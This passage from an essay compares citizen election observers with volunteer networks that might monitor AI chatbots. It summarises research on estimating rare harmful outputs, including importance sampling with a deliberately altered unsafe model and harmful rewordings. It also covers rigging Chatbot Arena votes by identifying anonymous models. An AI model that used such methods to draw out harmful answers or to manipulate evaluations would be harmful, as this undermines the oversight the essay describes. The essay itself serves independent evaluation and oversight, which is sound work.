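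This would work for errors that affect users roughly at random. If errors had a correlation of 0.1 within each volunteer's conversations, 3 million conversations would be equivalent to fewer than 100,000 independent ones. People would also have to read some of the conversations the screen rejected to find what it missed, and finding a very rare mistake would mean reading an enormous number of them.

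### Following up a report

Some harms are rare only because few people ask the question that causes them. The 300 people a week who are told the wrong dose of a heart drug in Tamil account for about one in 23 million conversations on a service with 7 billion a week, so a random sample would almost certainly miss the error. But if half the people who ask that question are told the wrong dose, a volunteer who asks it ten times is almost certain to see the error.

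The volunteer first has to know what to ask, and open reports can help with that. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that descriptions of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone following the posts could have noticed the increase almost immediately, but could not have learned from them how common such use was. A targeted sample could then measure how the chatbot behaves in those conversations, but not in others.

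A random sample that contains no cases of a harm is still useful after a report has proved that the harm exists. Drug regulators often face this situation when patients report a side effect that never appeared in trials. Their guidance advises against calculating the side effect's frequency from the reports and recommends using 3/*n* from the trials as an upper limit, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The true frequency may be much lower. Similarly, volunteers who found no cases in 50,000 conversations could confirm a reported harm and add that it probably affects fewer than 6 conversations in 100,000.

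### Estimating rare answers to one question

Other harms are rare because the chatbot answers the same question safely almost every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

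They also reduced the number of answers needed by altering a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sampling from this unsafe version, and correcting for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version than in the original counts as a thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

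The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a private model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers with the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to a harmful answer. But ordinary chatbot apps don't let users branch a half-written answer this way.

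Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording sometimes greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of giving one to a reworded version. Ten thousand volunteers using their own words might find such a version when a fixed script would not.

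### Forecasting from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared. They measured each test question's probability *p* of producing a harmful answer and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

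In one study, misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a provider, but not to publish as a rate. The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, and volunteers would have to ask each question many times.

Reusing old conversations takes fewer resources. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. For three GPT-5 models, the resulting rates of bad behaviour were, on average, within about a factor of three of those in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which the old conversations hardly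 cover. Volunteers could use this method without giving up any private conversations.

Williams and colleagues point out that even a million regenerated replies would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

The table below assumes independent conversations and readers who make no mistakes, so a real network would need more conversations than it shows.

| Harm frequency | Daily cases among a billion conversations | Random conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Network that could detect it |
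|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 300 | A few dozen volunteers |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 | 600 volunteers giving five conversations each; 10,000 could also estimate the rate fairly well |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 volunteers giving five each, with a second reader for every flag |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 volunteers giving five each, or fewer if they can oversample the risky topics |
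| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | Volunteers whose software screens millions of conversations, or open reporting with targeted follow-up |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 3 billion | Open reporting, if someone recognises the harm, or a search of the provider's logs |

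## Access, independence and false observers

Even a large network of volunteers cannot monitor an AI system if the provider closes their accounts. Election observers also depend on the people they are checking. In many countries, they need accreditation, a permit from the election authority, to observe in a polling station.

### Permission to watch

Authorities that dislike scrutiny can delay permits instead of banning observation. Uganda's electoral commission opened accreditation for the 2026 general election in April 2025. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2025) reports that by August, well-known civil-society groups were complaining that the commission had blocked their applications while approving less experienced organisations. A late approval can be almost as damaging as a refusal, because a group needs weeks to recruit and train people near its sampled stations.

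A Tanzanian law of February 2024 lets the election commission accept or reject observers at its discretion, according to Zawya's *Tanzania excludes EAC, SADC on observers list for October 28 polls*. Observers can lose their permits for breaking any of the country's laws. In 2025 the commission told international missions to submit each observer's name and the areas where they would work. An authority that had such detailed plans from a citizen group could work out which polling stations were in the group's secret sample. ISS Africa notes that Tanzania had already kept major international observers away from its previous general election.

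Access also varies within the United States. By June 2026, 38 states and Washington, D.C. explicitly allowed nonpartisan observers to see at least part of the election process, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Nonpartisan Election Observers*. In Arizona in 2022, Carter Center observers were not allowed inside polling places or at the count, according to the center's *The Case for Nonpartisan Election Observation*. They watched officials test equipment and train poll workers, and tried to follow the count on the official video feeds.

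Two international declarations set out what observers should expect. The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), developed by more than 20 organisations and published online by the ACE Project, states that an organisation should not send a mission unless the host country guarantees access to every stage of the election and to all election technology, without requiring a confidentiality agreement. The authorities may not choose individual observers or interfere with what they publish.

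GNDEM's *Declaration of Global Principles*, the 2012 counterpart for citizen observers, calls for timely accreditation and says citizen groups should not get less access than international missions, journalists or party agents. Neither declaration can force a government to comply. An international mission can decline to observe in protest, but citizen groups may still want to document what happens in their own country. GNDEM therefore allows them to observe only some places, or to gather information outside polling stations, as long as they explain what kept them out and how it probably affected their findings.

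### Facebook and two groups of volunteers

Companies can exclude observers too. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their other research on the platform. The company said they had broken its rules against automated data collection, and that it had acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator. A senior FTC official replied that the order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

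AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, studied which pictures Instagram's algorithm favoured, using a browser add-on that collected posts from the feeds of about 1,500 volunteers. Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected in May 2021, and AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July because it feared a lawsuit it couldn't afford. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

Facebook's privacy objection had some basis. Volunteers can consent to share their own feeds, but they can't consent for friends whose posts appear there. Facebook had also been embarrassed by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app collected data from millions of people who had never used it. But a company could use the same argument against almost any independent check. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted other people's data as soon as the data arrived, and a neutral privacy expert could have checked that claim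 without stopping the project.

### What volunteers may do with a chatbot

Consumer terms for AI services usually allow people to ask questions, keep the answers and publish them. They commonly forbid users to extract outputs automatically or get around safety measures. Volunteers who paste in a question about heart pills and save the reply are therefore probably within the terms. A browser extension that records one conversation in 20 complies less clearly, because a provider could call it automated extraction.

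Volunteers could avoid some of this risk by downloading their own chat history, which ChatGPT and Claude both allow. In the European Union, people also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. Software on the volunteer's computer could then draw a random sample from the download, and the provider would have little reason to object.

Testing for serious misuse is riskier, since the tester has to ask for things the rules forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security holes. To prevent abuse, researchers would have to follow rules on protecting privacy and reporting what they find, and an outside body such as a university could help decide who was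 acting in good faith.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports on, because the same flaw may affect several companies' models. For volunteers, the most important detail would be who qualifies, since a promise limited to people with university posts would exclude most of them.

The law offers less protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI bias and harmful outputs from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problems came from companies' terms and account suspensions, which the exemption would not have changed.

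The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers stronger rights, but only over online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from these services to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. Volunteers couldn't apply on their own but could work with a university that did.

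The Act was written with social media and search in mind, so it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine if the Commission designates it. The Act applies more clearly to images that Grok posts on X, because the Commission has already designated X. X still blocked AlgorithmWatch's study of sexual images on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

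Some companies instead invite researchers to test their models. This can give outsiders access they would not otherwise get, but the company chooses the researchers and may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the 2005 declaration, an election mission should turn down such terms. AI researchers can reasonably accept them when the alternative is no access, as long as they tell readers about the conditions and don't call the work independent observation.

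### Why volunteers cost money

Unpaid observers still need organisers, training, equipment and money for expenses. The ACE Project warns that groups without money struggle to observe elections thoroughly. It adds that if one group pays generous allowances, others may find it harder to recruit volunteers.

The same applies to monitoring AI. If each of 10,000 volunteers needs help once a month with a broken app, a confusing question or a distressing conversation, and each request takes six minutes, answering them takes 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time jobs. That doesn't include writing software, checking doses or replying to a provider's lawyers.

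Foreign aid has paid for much of the world's citizen observation. According to the ACE Project, groups that rely on donors can look foreign-run, and the money may arrive too late for the election. Governments exploit this suspicion, as Russia did when it labelled Golos a "foreign agent". NAMFREL in the Philippines sought support from local businesses instead, partly to show that honest elections were in the community's own interest. Relying on businesses can also limit a group's independence, since they may favour a candidate.

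Relying on one large donor is also dangerous. The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025, then cancelled most programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Securing Elections in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop that discussed the consequences for observer missions, among other topics. NDI had itself depended heavily on American government money. In its January 2026 guide to monitoring generative AI, which the Swedish government's aid agency paid for, NDI wrote that funding for citizen observers was falling worldwide.

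### Who could pay for AI observers?

Any funder can use the rule in GNDEM's declaration that observers own their data, analysis and conclusions and decide when and how to publish them within the law. Observer groups must also refuse money that would create a conflict of interest.

| Source of money | Main danger | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary grants from providers | A provider can stop paying after a bad report | None that is adequate |
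| A compulsory levy on providers | Whoever distributes the money can punish critics | An independent board that awards grants for several years |
| Governments | A government may protect its own AI companies or suddenly change its priorities | Money from several countries |
| Foundations | Donors may hold shares in AI companies or have strong views about AI | Disclosure, and a limit on each donor's share |
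| Members and small donors | Income may be low and depend on the news | A reserve to cover quiet years |

Under the 2005 declaration, international missions should not accept money or infrastructural support from the government whose election they observe. For AI, infrastructural support would include free accounts or computing credits from a provider. The provider could also use these gifts to identify which accounts to treat well. Volunteers should pay for ordinary subscriptions instead. The drug-dose test needed 100 people with the paid version, which would cost $2,000 for a month if each subscription were $20.

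A levy on providers looks best for a large permanent network, because they couldn't withdraw the money from a critic. But a levy would need a law, so a new group would probably have to start with foundations and small donors. The group could limit any one source to, say, a fifth of its budget, so that if a donor left after an unwelcome report, it would have to make cuts but could continue.

### Monitors who approve flawed elections

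Some monitors praise elections that better observers condemn. Ten organisations monitored Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. Citizen observers found the same 86% figure at every station in one district. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries, called the election competitive, open and free in a ten-page report.

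In *Zombies Ahead* (2024), Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather call such monitors low-quality, meaning neither willing nor able to report fraud. They may send a handful of people who arrive for election day and visit few or no polling stations. Some have praised the election before the polls closed.

The researchers collected data on 141 international monitoring organisations at 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. Attendance by high-quality monitors stayed roughly level, so by 2020 both kinds attended about the same number of elections.

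No master list of bad monitors existed, so the researchers tried two simple tests. An organisation failed the first if it had not signed the 2005 declaration, and 107 had not. It failed the second if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages, which was true of 113 organisations, including 14 signatories. The tests gave different results for 22 of the 141 organisations, since those 14 signatories failed only the second and eight non-signatories failed only the first.

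Some of the labels are debatable, and an organisation with a poor record can still report accurately on a particular election. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) counts as low-quality because it has not signed and its members don't let it release final reports, although it trains its observers and has a code of conduct. In 2025 Tanzania left SADC off a list of approved observers. SADC eventually sent a mission, which reported that voters in most areas had been unable to express their democratic will.

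### Where they turn up

A country's level of democracy predicted the presence of these monitors in only some of the analyses. Partial democracies were more likely to host them than either the most democratic or the most autocratic countries.

Ties to Russia were a more consistent predictor. With other factors held at their averages, a country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting at least one low-quality monitor, compared with 60% for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. Russia began promoting friendly monitors in the early 2000s, after the OSCE had criticised elections in several former Soviet countries and protests had brought down some of their governments.

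Membership of regional organisations mattered too. The chance was about 58% for countries whose fellow members were mostly very undemocratic and 37% for those whose fellow members were more democratic. This link was weaker once the researchers accounted for organisations that include Russia. Many regional bodies expect their members to invite observers, which helps explain why democratic Botswana often hosts low-quality observers.

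These are correlations, so they don't prove that trade with Russia brings in bad monitors. The 42% figure for countries without such trade also means that other factors explain much of the pattern. Because a government may invite a weak monitor out of regional courtesy, the invitation alone is poor evidence that it plans to cheat.

Low-quality monitors can be useful to a government without convincing everyone. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite research that found fewer protests after flawed elections when monitors disagreed than when they were all critical. The data cover only international organisations, but there are also low-quality citizen groups.

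An AI provider could sponsor a friendly testing group in much the same way. The group might have a respectable name and a famous adviser, ask a chatbot 50 easy questions and declare it safe. The length of its reports would no longer be a useful check, because reports by high-quality election monitors averaged 43 pages and a language model can write 43 plausible pages in a few minutes. Asking for the full list of questions, every answer and the dates would be more useful, because others could then repeat part of the test.

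### A thousand votes on a leaderboard

A false observer can also be one person with many accounts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing AI models, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models, with ratings like those of chess players. AI companies advertise their models' rankings, so they have a motive to cheat.

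Hiding the models' names does not reliably prevent people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the site, an attacker who used this ability to vote consistently for or against one model could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The researchers worked with the site's developers to strengthen its defences.

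In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) raised a model's ranking with only hundreds of rigged votes in some simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes. Voting only when the favoured model appears is slow, because it appears in about 1% of comparisons. But the ratings are all connected, so votes in other comparisons can help it too. If a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's rating falls, and the favoured model may move above it without receiving a vote.

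Both results come from simulations and show that a large number of honest votes is weak protection when models next to each other in the ranking have almost equal ratings. They are not evidence that anyone has rigged the public ranking this way.

### Invented complaints

Open reporting is easier to attack than a ranking, because one person can choose both the target and what to report about it. Suppose a monitoring group investigates whenever complaints about a chatbot jump from 20 a day to 400. A competitor would need 380 invented complaints to trigger an investigation. A language model can write each one differently, so software that merges similar reports may fail to merge them.

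Something like this happened before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated about 8.5 million of them, often using real people's names without their consent. A college student had submitted more than 7 million opposing the repeal.

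A closed panel of volunteers is harder to flood because the organisers can check that each member is a real person with only one account. They need more than a name to check this, since the fake comments carried real names, but they can keep members' details from the provider and the public.

Checking identities won't keep out somebody who joins to lie. Suppose 20 members of a 400-person panel secretly work for a competitor, and every volunteer holds the same number of conversations. On an open web form, all 20 could complain about the chatbot's answers on the same drug on the same day. If software randomly assigns each question to two volunteers, both will be infiltrators for only about one question in 400, so nearly every false report can be compared with an honest one. A chatbot's answers vary, so a mismatch doesn't prove that someone lied, but organisers should call back a volunteer whose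 reports hardly ever match anyone else's.

The 20 could still distort the result if nobody checked their transcripts. If the true rate was 2% and they called every conversation dangerous, the panel would measure 6.9%. If they worked for the provider and called every conversation safe, the figure would fall only to 1.9%. When a harm is rare, a few dishonest observers can make a chatbot look much more dangerous but only slightly safer. A provider that wanted a good result would gain more by influencing the choice of questions or the people who analyse the answers.

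Organisers can make such influence easier to detect by publishing their method before the test and the data afterwards, with volunteers' names replaced by codes. Outsiders could then exclude the data from a suspicious group of volunteers and see whether the conclusion changed. A second organisation could repeat part of the test with its own people and money.

### Do people believe observers?

Honest observers may still fail to persuade the public. The Carter Center argues for more observation by citing a May 2023 survey of 900 voters in five American states, in which 83% said they would trust elections more if "objective nonpartisan observers" monitored them. But the question described the observers as objective, which an angry losing side would deny, and people often predict their own reactions poorly.

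Experiments provide better evidence. In *Can citizen election observation increase public confidence in US elections?*, Barker, Samet and Hyde (2026) randomly chose which American survey respondents to tell that nonpartisan citizen observers had assessed an election positively. Some surveys described an imaginary election that the respondent's preferred candidate had lost. Another used a real 2022 mission by the Carter Center in Fulton County, Georgia, which had faced false claims of fraud since the 2020 presidential election.

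The information raised confidence in the result and the process in every survey, including among Republicans, who distrusted elections most. In the imaginary election, it also made people more likely to accept that the declared winner had won. The effect came mainly from people who had been unsure. Barker and colleagues found little sign that the information persuaded the most determined sceptics.

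Respondents read about the observers in a survey and did not hear a defeated candidate call them frauds on television. The experiments also tested only positive assessments, so they don't show whether people would believe observers who reported serious problems.

A rise in confidence also doesn't mean that the observers deserve it. Sunn Bush and colleagues describe an earlier study in Tunisia, in which Arab League observers made an election seem more credible than observers from the European Union or the United States did. The Arab League had weaker methods, but Tunisians considered its observers fairly capable and unbiased. Studies in Tunisia and Zambia also found that people thought citizen observers less capable and less neutral than some international groups, so volunteers can't assume that being local will make people trust them.

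Nobody appears to have tested whether people read too much into a favourable report on an AI system, for example by assuming that a chatbot that did well on drug doses is also a safe companion for a depressed teenager. Organisers could show the report to some people and nothing to others, then ask both groups whether they would trust the chatbot with a question about medicine and with one about suicide. If the report raised trust on both subjects, the organisers would need to state more prominently what they had not tested.
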